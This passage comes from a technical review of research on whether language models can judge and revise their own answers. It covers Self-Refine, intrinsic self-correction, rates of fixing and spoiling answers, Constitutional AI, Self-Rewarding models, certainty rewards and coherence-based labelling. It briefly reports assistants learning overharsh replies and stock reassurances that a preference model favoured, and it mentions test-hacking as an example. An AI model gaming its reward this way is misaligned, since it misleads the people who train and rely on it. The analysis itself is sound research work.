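| Say what is wrong | Helps the model write a critique instead of continuing the document, but doesn't make the diagnosis correct |
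| Follow the critique | Helps a lot, because a critique works like an instruction |
| Leave correct work alone | Unclear, because a tuned model may treat a request to review as a request to change something |

### What Self-Refine improved

Madaan and colleagues refer to their models as "base" models, but they mostly mean models without the loop. GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 had all been through instruction tuning. These are some of the results for two of them:

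| Task | ChatGPT, first draft | ChatGPT, refined | GPT-4, first draft | GPT-4, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing the sentiment of a review | 11.4 | 43.2 | 3.8 | 36.2 |
| Replying in a conversation | 40.1 | 59.9 | 25.4 | 74.6 |
| Making a program faster | 23.9 | 27.5 | 27.3 | 36.0 |
| Writing a sentence with 20–30 given words | 44.0 | 67.0 | 15.0 | 45.0 |
| Grade-school mathematics | 74.8 | 75.0 | 92.9 | 93.1 |

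The figures for the first two tasks are the percentage of comparisons each version won. Those for the other tasks are the percentage of programs improved, words covered or problems solved.

The loop helped where a fault was visible in the text, such as a missing word, but made almost no difference in mathematics. For 94% of its mathematics solutions, ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good, although about a quarter of the solutions were wrong. At least three quarters of the wrong solutions must therefore have received this feedback.

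The researchers also read 35 cases from mathematics and program optimisation in which refinement failed. In 33% of them the feedback misidentified where the error was, and in 61% it suggested an unsuitable fix. The model failed to carry out good feedback in only 6%. So these tuned models could follow a critique but often couldn't write a correct one.

Vicuna-13B, a version of LLaMA-13B tuned on conversations from the web, wrote reasonable first drafts but couldn't reliably write feedback in the required format. Even when Madaan and colleagues supplied the feedback, it often repeated its draft or invented a conversation. They suggest that tuning on conversations prepares a model poorly for prompts built from worked examples. They also acknowledge that Vicuna may have needed different prompts from the ones they used for all the models. The result shows that being able to chat isn't enough for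 self-correction, but it can't show that base models would fail, since Vicuna is a tuned model.

Flan-T5, another instruction-tuned model, had a similar problem. *Learning from Mistakes via Cooperative Study Assistant for Large Language Models* (2023) gives an example in which the model, when asked why its answer about an ambiguous sentence was wrong, repeated most of the sentence. Such a prompt also assumes an error, so the model has no opportunity to defend a correct answer. Performance fell after two rounds of Self-Refine because the model kept revising answers that were already correct.

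The *Self-Refine* paper does include one result for what was probably a true base model, Codex (code-davinci-002), which OpenAI built for writing programs and listed as a base model at the time. The refinement loop improved its code by up to 13 percentage points. A strong base model can therefore run the whole process from examples in its prompt, at least for code, where the flaws to critique can be as visible as a slow loop or an unclear variable name.

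### Asking for less biased answers

Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, tested models with 810 million to 175 billion parameters after 50 to 1,000 steps of RLHF. The models answered questions that invite a stereotype and that the accompanying text doesn't answer, such as whether a grandfather or his grandson was uncomfortable using a phone. Some prompts added a request to avoid bias, and others also had the model reason about how to avoid it before answering.

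The largest model's bias score fell by 84% with both the request and the reasoning. The benefit appeared at 22 billion parameters and generally grew with model size. More RLHF reduced bias under every prompt, most strongly with the request alone. However, it did not significantly change how closely the models' pronoun choices followed the share of women in an occupation.

The correction could also go too far. When deciding whether to admit a student to a class, the largest model favoured white students by 3 percentage points without any request. With the request and the reasoning, it favoured Black students by 7 points.

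These experiments provide little evidence about revision, because the models never saw a draft of their own to find fault with. They only had to understand bias and follow an instruction about it. The comparison also has no base model, since even the earliest checkpoints had 50 steps of RLHF. Ganguli and colleagues mention earlier work in which a suitable prompt reduced Codex's bias on the same set of questions, so preference tuning may not be necessary. *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (2024) disputes the size threshold.

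### Reasoning without outside feedback

Later in 2023, the evidence on reasoning turned negative. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had four tuned models answer, review their answer and answer again, with nobody telling them whether they were right. They call this intrinsic self-correction. The accuracy of every model fell:

| Model | Mathematics, first answer | Mathematics, after two rounds | Common sense, first answer | Common sense, after two rounds |
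|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9% | 74.7% | 75.8% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4 | 95.5% | 89.0% | 82.0% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 91.5% | 90.0% | 84.0% | 83.0% |
| Llama-2-70b-chat | 62.0% | 36.5% | 64.0% | 36.5% |

The researchers used only 200 questions per benchmark for every model except GPT-3.5, so GPT-4-Turbo's losses amount to two or three questions and could be due to chance. Llama-2's losses are far too large for that, but they varied with the wording of the prompt. When the prompt asked Llama-2 to report serious problems, its mathematics accuracy was 43.5% after one round. Asking it instead to verify its answer and explain raised that figure to 58.0% but lowered its accuracy on common sense from 37.5% to 24.0%.

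Earlier papers had reported large gains on these benchmarks because they used the answer key to stop the revisions once an answer was right. When Huang and colleagues did the same, GPT-3.5's accuracy on common-sense questions rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. A model that learned nothing from reviewing its answers would do nearly as well. The questions have five options, so if the model replaced each wrong answer with a random guess among the options it hadn't tried, accuracy would reach about 82% after one round and 88% after two.

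A weak first prompt can also exaggerate the benefit of revision. In a task where the model had to write a sentence using many given words, the requirement to include all of them was clear in the feedback but not in the original first prompt. When Huang and colleagues added this requirement to the first prompt, first drafts covered 81.8% of the words, and revision lowered coverage to 75.1%.

In their survey, Kamoi and colleagues call experiments unrealistic if they rely on an answer key, and unfair if the model could have produced a better first answer. They found that for some tasks in *Self-Refine*, the first prompt contained mislabelled examples while the later prompts contained correctly labelled ones. They raise a related objection to Constitutional AI, in which a model revises harmful replies that it wrote without any instruction to be harmless.

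In their survey, Kamoi and colleagues conclude that no major work had shown successful revision by prompting alone on general tasks under fair conditions. The exceptions are tasks where checking is much easier than answering. If a model lists politicians born in New York, for instance, it can check each name separately. They also found that many methods that train models to write feedback use more than 100,000 examples. Since 1,000 examples were enough to give Llama-3.1-8B base a usable YES-or-NO verdict, learning to write a useful critique may take far more data than learning to give a verdict. However, they note that researchers had hardly explored smaller training sets for feedback.

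Tests of revision should also compare it with other uses of the same computing power. Huang and colleagues gave a model grade-school mathematics problems and compared a debate among three copies of it with a majority vote. With nine responses each, the debate got 83.0% of the problems right and the vote 88.2%. Voting doesn't require the model to criticise anything, so it is an obvious alternative for base models.

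### Fixing wrong answers and spoiling right ones

The change in accuracy depends on two rates. Suppose that a model's first answers are right with probability $A$, and that revision fixes a share $r$ of the wrong answers and spoils a share $h$ of the right ones. Then

$$\text{change in accuracy} = (1-A)\,r - A\,h$$

At 80% accuracy, fixing 20% of the errors adds 4 percentage points. Spoiling 5% of the right answers removes 4 points, so the model gains nothing even though it fixes errors at four times the rate at which it creates them. The break-even point depends heavily on the first accuracy:

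| First accuracy | Share of right answers it can spoil before losing the benefit of fixing 20% of errors |
|---|---|
| 40% | 30% |
| 60% | 13.3% |
| 80% | 5% |
| 95% | 1.1% |

A lenient verifier can produce the rates in the 80% example. Suppose the model accepts 90% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones, and rewrites only those it rejects. If half of its rewrites are right, it fixes $0.4 \times 0.5 = 20\%$ of the errors and spoils $0.1 \times 0.5 = 5\%$ of the right answers, so accuracy stays at 80%. If the model instead drew new answers until it accepted one, the same verdicts would raise accuracy to 85.7%, assuming all questions are equally hard.

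Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, measured how often 11 chat and instruct models kept their right answers (the confidence level) and how often they fixed their wrong ones (the critique score). Models from the same family tended to behave alike. Both sizes of Llama 3 revised readily, while the Qwen2.5 models tended to keep their answers. Yang and colleagues suggest that pretraining data may be responsible, but models in a family usually also share a post-training recipe.

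They could shift these rates with the prompt, but usually only by trading one ability for the other. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the tuned Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters started at 62.3% accuracy:

| Prompt for the second answer | Right answers kept | Wrong answers fixed | Resulting accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the question again | 86.0% | 29.8% | 64.8% |
| Encourage confidence | 96.1% | 8.9% | 63.2% |
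| Encourage criticism | 54.6% | 62.3% | 57.5% |

The accuracies for the last two prompts follow from the formula. Encouraging criticism made the model less accurate overall, even though it more than doubled the share of errors the model fixed.

Worked examples had the same effect as instructions. Yang and colleagues put four examples in the prompt and varied how many showed a right first answer being kept. With more of these, the model kept more of its right answers and fixed fewer of its wrong ones. This matters for base models, which usually need examples to perform the task. If every example shows a successful correction, a base model may learn to always change its answer.

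### Why recent results disagree

Two studies from 2026 reported different effects of asking models to revise their answers, though the second study's results varied by task. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, June 2026) reported gains on all its benchmarks when the results of five models were pooled. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, September 2026) compared five revision prompts on BoolQ, and all five lowered the average accuracy of 11 models. Zhang also studied 29 models on a wider set of tasks. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause, a test of causal inference.

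Both papers count how many answers changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong, which gives the two rates:

| Model and task | First accuracy | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, SAT | 34.6% | 50% | 6% | +30.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, multiple-choice reasoning | 35.0% | 20% | 38% | −0.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Humanity's Last Exam | 11.0% | 12% | 77% | +2.5 |
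| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 35% | 19% | +25.5 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 85.8% | 21% | 1% | +1.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 35% | 5% | −1.1 |

The task explains part of the disagreement. In the SAT task, the model must assign true or false to each variable so that a logical formula is true. Finding such an assignment can be very hard, but checking one only requires substituting the values into the formula. Answering a BoolQ question again offers no comparable check. All five models improved on the SAT task, and revision removed about two thirds of their errors on average. Within a broader set of reasoning tasks, Stav and colleagues also found larger gains on the tasks that two judge models rated as easier to verify.

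The change in accuracy after revision also depends on the first accuracy. The two Llama models in the table fixed the same share of their errors, and the smaller one spoiled right answers at more than three times the rate. The smaller model still gained 25.5 points while the larger one lost 1.1, because it had far more errors to fix and far fewer right answers to spoil. Its first accuracy of 17.4% is suspiciously low, since the older Llama 3 model of the same size scored 71.0% on the same benchmark in Yang and colleagues' test. Many of its first answers may therefore have failed because of the prompt, the length limit or the extraction of the final number, and a second attempt could fix such failures without the model judging the mathematics at all.

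Revision can also raise accuracy without the model recognising its errors. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 was right 11.0% of the time at first and 13.5% after revision, but only 2.5% of its answers were right both times. If the two attempts had been unrelated, about 1.5% would have been right both times, so revising was close to starting again. This model's gain wasn't statistically significant on its own. Stav and colleagues didn't compare revision with drawing several answers and voting, so part of the pooled gains may come from the extra reasoning.

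Revision can help or hurt the same model on the same benchmark, depending on the setup. It raised Qwen2.5-7B's BoolQ accuracy from 58.8% to 60.9% in Yang and colleagues' test, but lowered it from 80.8% to 72.3% in Zhang's. In the first test, the model fixed 13.8% of its wrong answers and spoiled 6.1% of its right ones. At those rates, it would lose 2.3 points if it started from 80.8%, so the higher starting point can explain the change from a gain to a loss, but not the whole 8.5-point drop. The revision prompt probably explains much of the rest, since Zhang found that more forceful instructions to switch answers spoiled more right answers than they fixed wrong ones. The most neutral of his five prompts did the least harm.

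Zhang also trained small classifiers to decide whether to revise, using information such as the confidence of the first answer. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, this raised accuracy to 86.0%, well above that of both the first answers and the revised ones. He treats this finding as exploratory because he couldn't confirm that the training and test data were separate for every reported result. If it holds up, a similar classifier could help a base model that revises indiscriminately, because the classifier would use the model's probabilities and wouldn't need a stated verdict.

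### Revision by models still in pretraining

None of these studies was designed to compare base models with tuned ones. The most extensive evidence on base models comes from Shah, Rushton and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training*. They tested 40 checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo 2 models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. All the checkpoints predate the midtraining phase, whose data includes the FLAN instruction collection, so the models' abilities can't have come from that collection.

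The researchers gave each checkpoint a question followed by reasoning that led to a wrong answer, then added the word "Wait," and let the model continue. They ran two versions of this test on six datasets covering mathematics, code, logic and trivia. In the first, other models had introduced most of the errors into correct reasoning, for example by changing a starting quantity or leaving out a step. In the second, the reasoning was the checkpoint's own failed attempt, so only this version tests self-correction in the sense used here.

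The paper's main measure is very easy to satisfy. It counts a pair of one checkpoint and one dataset as a success if the model corrected at least one answer. By this measure, 231 of the 240 pairs succeeded with supplied errors and 154 with the model's own. The paper describes the second figure as correction in about 64.2% of "task attempts", but it is the share of pairs, and the share of errors corrected could be far smaller. A pair could also succeed by chance, since some datasets contain hundreds of questions and a second attempt may happen to be right. But the test with the model's own errors was unusually hard, because it used only questions that every checkpoint of that size had got wrong.

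Over pretraining, the models' tendency to object to their own wrong answers grew more steadily than their ability to fix them. With supplied errors, accuracy correlated with the logarithm of pretraining compute at 0.70 to 0.84, depending on the dataset. With the model's own errors, the correlation ranged from 0.09 to 0.69. The models also pointed out a problem in their own reasoning more often as pretraining went on, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.88.

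These objections can be quite specific. A 7-billion-parameter checkpoint trained on only 38 billion tokens generated an objection to a supplied solution because 42.6 is not a whole number, then began to solve the problem again.

Shah and colleagues also compared "Wait," with no added text and with "Wait, I made a mistake". On mathematics problems with supplied errors, accuracy after "Wait," fitted the formula

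$$\text{acc}_{\text{Wait}} = e\,\text{acc}_{\text{told}} + (1-e)\,\text{acc}_{\text{silent}}$$

where $e$ is how often the model points out an error after "Wait,", $\text{acc}_{\text{told}}$ is its accuracy when the prompt states that there is a mistake, and $\text{acc}_{\text{silent}}$ is its accuracy when nothing is added and it doesn't mention an error. If these were 0.4, 60% and 20%, for example, accuracy after "Wait," would be 36%. Once a model had pointed out an error, it did about as well as a model that had been told of one. Stating that there is an error therefore seems to be a large part of the difficulty for these base models, and they can often carry on from there without instruction tuning.

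However, every answer in these tests was wrong, so Shah and colleagues measured how often the models fixed wrong answers but not how often they spoiled right ones. A model that learned to write "that's not right" after every "Wait," would point out every error, and the results would not show that it also rejected right answers.

The missing rate could easily reverse the conclusion. Suppose a checkpoint solves 60% of the problems and "Wait," leads it to fix 10% of its errors, which adds 4 points. Changing 6.7% of its right answers to wrong ones would cancel that gain. Adding "Wait," after the checkpoints' correct solutions too would measure this rate. Repeating the test after instruction tuning and after DPO would then show whether each stage makes a model better at fixing its errors, or only more or less willing to change its answers.

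## Training a model on its own judgements

Selection, steering and revision improve one answer at a time without changing the model's weights. A developer can also use self-evaluation to change the weights, so that the model's first answers improve. In the simplest version, the model writes several answers to each question and judges them, and the developer trains the model on the answers it accepted.

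This training also teaches the model its judge's mistakes. Suppose the model answers a question correctly with probability $p$, and accepts a share $T$ of its right answers and a share $F$ of its wrong ones. If it learns to reproduce the accepted answers exactly, its new probability $p'$ of being right satisfies

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{T}{F}$$

With $p$ at 60%, $T$ at 90% and $F$ at 60%, accuracy rises to 69% after one round and 92% after five, provided $T$ and $F$ stay the same. But if the model has learned a falsehood relevant to the question, it might accept 60% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones. Accuracy then falls to 50% after one round and about 16% after five. A selection method with the same judge would also choose badly, but it wouldn't make the right answer rarer among the model's samples.

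Real training levels off sooner than the formula suggests. The Qwen-1.5 models that Song and colleagues trained this way did so within two or three rounds.

The judgement can be a stated verdict, such as a score or a choice between two answers. It can also be implicit in how concentrated the model's token probabilities are, or in how many of its sampled answers agree. Every base model produces token probabilities and samples, so it can supply an implicit signal even if, when asked whether an answer is correct, its "Yes" or "No" doesn't depend on the answer.

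### A base model as the judge

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained an assistant at Anthropic to be harmless. Instead of human labels of harm, they used 16 written principles, such as an instruction to choose the less harmful reply.

In the first stage, a model tuned with RLHF to be helpful replied to harmful requests, criticised each reply according to a principle and rewrote it. The researchers then fine-tuned a base model on the rewritten replies and ordinary helpful ones. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were generally less harmful than the originals. For large models, asking for a revision without a critique worked almost as well, so the improvement didn't depend on an accurate critique.

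In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two replies to each prompt, and a feedback model chose the less harmful one. The feedback model in the main version was a base model. Its prompt contained solved examples, a principle, the conversation and the two replies as options (A) and (B). The researchers used the relative probability of the two options as the label. They collected 182,831 of these labels and added 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness. A preference model trained on both sets then supplied the reward for reinforcement learning.

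The model that wrote the text and the model that judged it had different weights, so this is self-evaluation only in a loose sense. It is still good evidence that a base model's judgements can be useful for training, at least when the model only has to choose between two options and the fault is visible in the text.

Bai and colleagues also tried having the feedback model reason in writing before it chose. They used the helpful RLHF model because it typically wrote better reasoning than a base model. But the model usually named its preferred option in its reasoning, so the probabilities that followed were close to 0% or 100% even when the two options were almost equally good. They therefore limited the probabilities to between 40% and 60%. Without this limit, the assistant learned to give more extreme replies.

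The effect of the limit follows from how a preference model learns. If the label gives reply A a probability of $q$, the standard loss is lowest when A's score exceeds B's by

$$\log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

This difference is 4.6 for a label of 0.99 and 0.41 for a label of 0.6. The limit therefore preserves the choice but makes the difference in reward about eleven times smaller, which also reduces the damage from a confident wrong verdict.

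The base model's labels needed no such limit, because they were already fairly well calibrated. Rounding them to 0 or 1 gave much worse results. The comparison doesn't show that RLHF caused the overconfidence in the other version, since the researchers changed the feedback model and added written reasoning at the same time.

Crowdworkers found the resulting assistants more harmless than assistants trained on human labels of harm. However, the test favoured the new method, because the researchers told crowdworkers to prefer replies that engage with a sensitive question over equally harmless evasive ones, whereas the older human labels had probably rewarded evasion. Too much training also made the new assistants overly harsh, or led them to add stock reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", which the preference model evidently scored highly.

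### A model that scores its own answers

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, used one model as both writer and judge. They first fine-tuned the base version of Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written instruction examples and 1,630 evaluation examples. Each evaluation example contains a reply, a short justification and a score out of 5. A model tuned on the instruction examples alone had written these evaluations, and the researchers kept those whose scores ranked the replies in the same order as humans had.

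The fine-tuned model then wrote four replies to each new prompt and scored each reply three times. The replies with the highest and lowest average scores became a preference pair for DPO. Yuan and colleagues did this twice:

| | Instruction examples only | With evaluation examples | After one round of DPO | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of replies ranked as people ranked them | 65.1% | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
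| Rank correlation with people | 0.253 | 0.279 | 0.331 | 0.349 |
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | not reported | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Average reply length | not reported | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |

By the measure in the first row, the evaluation examples improved the judge by 13.6 points, far more than the two rounds of DPO did. But the rank correlation rose more over the two rounds of DPO (0.070) than with the evaluation examples (0.026).

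Tied scores may explain the difference. With another scoring prompt, the model tuned only on instructions ranked 26.6% of pairs correctly, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so ties probably count as failures. The researchers had discarded some evaluation examples with the most common score to make the scores more varied. Training on the rest may have led the model to use more of the scale, which would reduce ties without necessarily improving its judgement.

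The model kept improving as a judge over the two rounds of DPO, although neither round added evaluation examples. Yuan and colleagues suggest that it became better at following instructions in general, including instructions to judge responses.

The rise in the win rate is harder to interpret because the replies more than doubled in length. GPT-4 decided the wins, and automatic judges tend to prefer longer replies. If the model has the same preference when it judges its own replies, each round of DPO teaches it to write more. The researchers also compared replies without knowing which model had written them, and they too preferred those from the later models. But they used only 50 instructions, and human readers can also favour longer replies.

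The self-generated feedback didn't improve performance on grade-school mathematics, where accuracy fell from 60.3% before the first round of DPO to 57.7% after the second. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reports that self-rewarding methods generally do poorly on mathematics, and has the model judge individual steps instead. *A Survey on Efficient Large Language Model Training* (2025) describes two methods that try to improve the judge directly: Self-Taught Evaluators, which trains a judge on synthetic comparisons, and Meta-Rewarding, in which the model also evaluates its own evaluations.

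Yuan and colleagues didn't test the untuned Llama 2 as a judge, so their experiment can't show whether the method would work without instruction tuning. They also relied on other models. Llama 2-Chat wrote the new prompts, and Claude 2 compared checkpoints to decide when training should stop.

In *Self-Judge*, Ye and Ng (2024) gave an instruction-tuned model reference answers to compare with its own replies as it scored them. They adjusted the scores according to how similar in meaning each reply was to its reference, then trained a judge to predict these adjusted scores without seeing the references. When this judge chose the best of 32 replies by WizardLM-13B, the model's AlpacaEval score rose from 89.17 to 92.48. The method needs no human scores, but it does need good reference answers.

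### Does a better judge make a better solver?

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, the model's judging and writing improved together, so it is unclear how much one helped the other. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* separates the two skills by training copies of the same model in different ways. One copy is rewarded for solving mathematics problems. The other is rewarded only for correctly judging whether its own solutions are right. It sees equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so it can't succeed by always giving the same verdict.

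All the models were instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5. The table gives their average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks and their accuracy in judging solutions written by another model:

| Model size | Solving, trained to solve | Solving, trained to verify | Judging, before training | Judging, trained to solve | Judging, trained to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 21.7% | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
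| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

The models trained to verify solved about as many problems as those trained to solve, and they wrote much shorter solutions. At 7 billion parameters, their solutions averaged 1,152 tokens, compared with 4,458 for the models trained to solve. Training to solve did little to improve judgement in the smaller models, but at 7 billion parameters it improved judgement almost as much as training to verify did.

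The comparison in solving is less impressive because training to solve seems to have achieved little. On the MATH-500 benchmark, a majority vote over 32 solutions by the smallest model was right 52.2% of the time before training, 54.2% after training to solve and 55.2% after training to verify. The 10,240-token limit may also have cut off some answers from the models trained to solve, since the largest of these models averaged 7,053 tokens on one set of competition problems.

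Learning to verify could improve solving because the model reasons in writing before it gives a verdict, and one way to check an answer is to work through the problem again. Training to verify would then include practice at solving. This would explain why it does more than teach the model to attach the word "correct" to a signal it already has.

Alternating between the two kinds of training gave the best results at 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, with average solving accuracies of 22.7% and 40.3%. At 3 billion parameters it reached 29.4%, about the same as training only to verify. The correctness labels for both kinds of training came from an answer key, so the experiment shows that a model can learn to judge its own work from outside feedback, but not whether it could learn to do so from its own verdicts. The experiment also didn't include any base models.

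### Rewarding certainty

Methods based on implicit signals don't ask the model for a verdict. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, tested three rewards that depend only on the model's token probabilities. One of them, self-certainty, is

$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(U \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

This reward measures how far the model's distribution $\pi$ over possible next tokens is from the uniform distribution $U$, in which every token is equally likely. It is averaged over the tokens of a solution $y$ to a problem $x$. The other two rewards are the average log-probability of the solution's tokens and the negative of the average entropy of $\pi$. Zhang and colleagues show that, under simplifying assumptions, all three push the model towards more concentrated distributions.

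The model writes eight solutions to each problem, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. The reward doesn't depend on whether a solution is right, so training can improve reasoning only if the model tends to be more certain when it is right.

With self-certainty as the reward, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-3B responded differently:

| Model and benchmark | Before training | 20 steps | 40 steps | 80 steps |
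|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, MATH-500 | 52.4% | 58.3% | 52.6% | 45.4% |
| Tuned, MATH-500 | 63.6% | 62.1% | 59.1% | 49.6% |
| Base, grade-school mathematics | 64.9% | 77.8% | 75.6% | 67.0% |
| Tuned, grade-school mathematics | 86.0% | 82.1% | 80.2% | 74.5% |

The base model's accuracy rose at first and then fell, while the tuned model's fell from the start. Even at its best, the base model was less accurate than the tuned model had been before this training.

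The early improvement was almost entirely a matter of format. Before training, the base model reached the right answer on 291 of the MATH-500 problems, but 31 of these answers weren't in the required format and earned no credit. After 20 steps it reached 289 right answers, and only one was in the wrong format. So the model solved no more problems than before, and the higher score came from presenting the answers correctly. After 40 steps, the number of right answers had fallen to 261. (Zhang and colleagues give 235, but the categories in their breakdown add up to 261, which also matches the accuracy they report.)

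Zhang and colleagues explain the rise and fall by changes in entropy, or how spread out a model's probabilities are. Base models usually begin with higher entropy. Training makes them more certain, so they use fewer words such as "but", "wait" and "maybe" that introduce a new line of thought. At first this helps because the model no longer keeps checking a correct answer until it runs out of space. Later, the model commits to its first idea. In one example, a model correctly found the remainder of a polynomial division but kept discussing it until it reached the length limit. After 80 steps of training, it gave a short, wrong answer.

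To test this explanation, they averaged the weights of the base and tuned models in different proportions. Mixtures with at most 15% of the tuned model had a starting entropy of at least 0.489 and improved with training. The 20% mixture, which started at 0.436, and the tuned model, which started at 0.377, improved little, if at all. This fits the explanation, but adding more of the tuned model probably also made the answers better formatted, which would leave less to gain from training. Training the base model on the answer format first, then rewarding certainty, would help separate the two explanations.

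The results for other models also suggest that length and format matter a lot. The paper lists Qwen3-4B as a base model, but Qwen uses that name for the post-trained version and calls the base model Qwen3-4B-Base. If the researchers used the post-trained version, a tuned model can benefit too. With the entropy reward, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 59.1% to 79.8% after 60 steps. On competition problems, where the length limit was nearly seven times higher, its accuracy fell from 50.0% to 38.5%.

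Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a base model trained on large amounts of mathematics, mostly kept improving. Its accuracy on grade-school problems rose from 26.5% to 83.0% after 80 steps with the entropy reward. Since it had already solved 53.2% of the much harder MATH-500 problems, its low starting score probably reflects a formatting problem too.

Agreement among samples can also serve as the reward. Test-time reinforcement learning, a related method that Zhang and colleagues describe but did not test, uses the most common answer to each question as its label. In the earlier example of a model that gives answer A 70% of the time and is right 58% of the time, training on the majority answer would raise accuracy to 70%. A majority vote would reach the same accuracy without training, and the trained model would always answer the other 30% of questions incorrectly. Training on agreement can therefore replace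 the vote, but to do better, the model would have to learn something from one question that helps with another.

### Labels that predict one another

A model's certainty is a poor guide to correctness when it mostly reflects style. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025) introduces Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), a method that instead looks for labels that make sense together. A base model labels a set of examples as true or false without being shown any correct labels. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the labels it chose.

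ICM scores a complete set of labels $D$ by

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus (x_i,y_i)\big) - I(D)$$

The sum measures mutual predictability, which is how well the model can predict each label $y_i$ for its example $x_i$ from all the other labelled examples. $I(D)$ counts logical contradictions, such as two different answers to the same problem both labelled "True", and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms.

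Suppose the set contains the statements "honesty is more harmless than lying" and "writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests", along with the reverse of each. The consistency rule doesn't allow a statement and its reverse to both be true. If the prompt labels the statement about honesty "True", the model gives a higher probability to "True" for the one about correct code, because both fit the same idea of harmlessness.

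The search begins with about eight random labels. At each step, the algorithm picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the others, and resolves any contradictions. It keeps the change if $U$ rises. To help it escape a poor set of early labels, it also sometimes keeps a change that lowers $U$, but does so less often as the search goes on.

Wen and colleagues compared models trained on these labels with models trained on labels from other sources. They used the base version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters for mathematics and the 70-billion-parameter version for truthfulness and helpfulness:

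| Task | Benchmark or human labels | GPT-4o's labels | The base model's own labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging solutions to grade-school problems | 78.1% | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| Judging answers to questions that invite misconceptions | 92.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% |
| Telling which of two blog posts a man wrote | 80.5% | 77.0% | 79.7% |

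For the choice between replies, each human training label came from one crowdworker, while each test label came from a majority of four. The model therefore did better than one trained on individual crowdworkers' labels, a lower standard than careful human judgement. Human annotators were right about the blog posts only 60% of the time.

When asked directly, the base models often did no better than chance on the first three tasks, even with a carefully designed prompt. They must therefore have had information about quality that their direct verdicts didn't reflect. The study of competition problems used the same 8-billion-parameter base model, which learned to give a usable verdict from 1,000 labelled examples. ICM achieved something similar on easier problems without correct labels.

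The judgements in these experiments were mostly about texts the model hadn't written, and a model may be worse at recognising its own mistakes. In the mathematics task, part of the signal may also have come from agreement between solutions' answers. If one solution that ends in "50" has the label "True", the model can predict "True" for another solution to the same problem with the same answer, without following the reasoning in either. Testing ICM with only one solution per problem would show how much this agreement contributes.

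Wen and colleagues tested whether the base models simply tolerate wrong labels. They randomly changed some correct labels until the set was only as accurate as the ICM labels, and the results were clearly worse. The mistakes in the ICM labels therefore seem to fit the model's own understanding of the task, which would explain why they do less harm. But training on ICM labels can't correct the model's consistent mistakes, because those will also look coherent.

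ICM finds only concepts that are prominent in the model. On a task designed so that the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun, it did no better than chance, because nothing in the model's idea of a good poem favours the sun. This failure is harmless because the result is obviously useless. It would be more worrying if a concept close to the intended one were more prominent, such as what sounds true instead of what is true. The labels could then be coherent but wrong, and someone would need correct labels to notice the error.

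ICM also worked in a larger training run. The base version of Claude 4 Sonnet labelled 5,000 comparisons between replies, and Wen and colleagues used the labels to train a reward model and then an assistant. They trained a second assistant in the same way using Anthropic's own human labels. A reward model that Anthropic used for Claude 4 Opus gave the two assistants equal scores on average. The one trained without human labels scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. This is the strongest evidence that a base model's judgements can replace human ones in training, though it relies on another model's scores.

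*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why such methods work. It treats coherence, the joint probability that the model gives to its behaviour across many contexts, as a way to prevent overfitting. A few correct labels are compatible with many rules, and coherence favours the rules that are most probable under the pretrained model. The paper recommends using a pretrained model for this because it is the best available approximation to the process that produced the data. But a model that closely approximates human writing also reproduces common human errors, which weakens the guarantee that coherence provides.

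### What each method needs at the start

Methods that don't use the model's stated verdicts still need some outside information. For example, rewarding certainty requires no labels during training, but someone has to stop the training before accuracy falls, and they need problems with known answers to tell when that is.

| Method | What the starting model must be able to do | What people or other models supply |
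|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI, second stage | Choose between two replies, with examples in the prompt | Principles, human comparisons of helpfulness and an RLHF model for the first stage |
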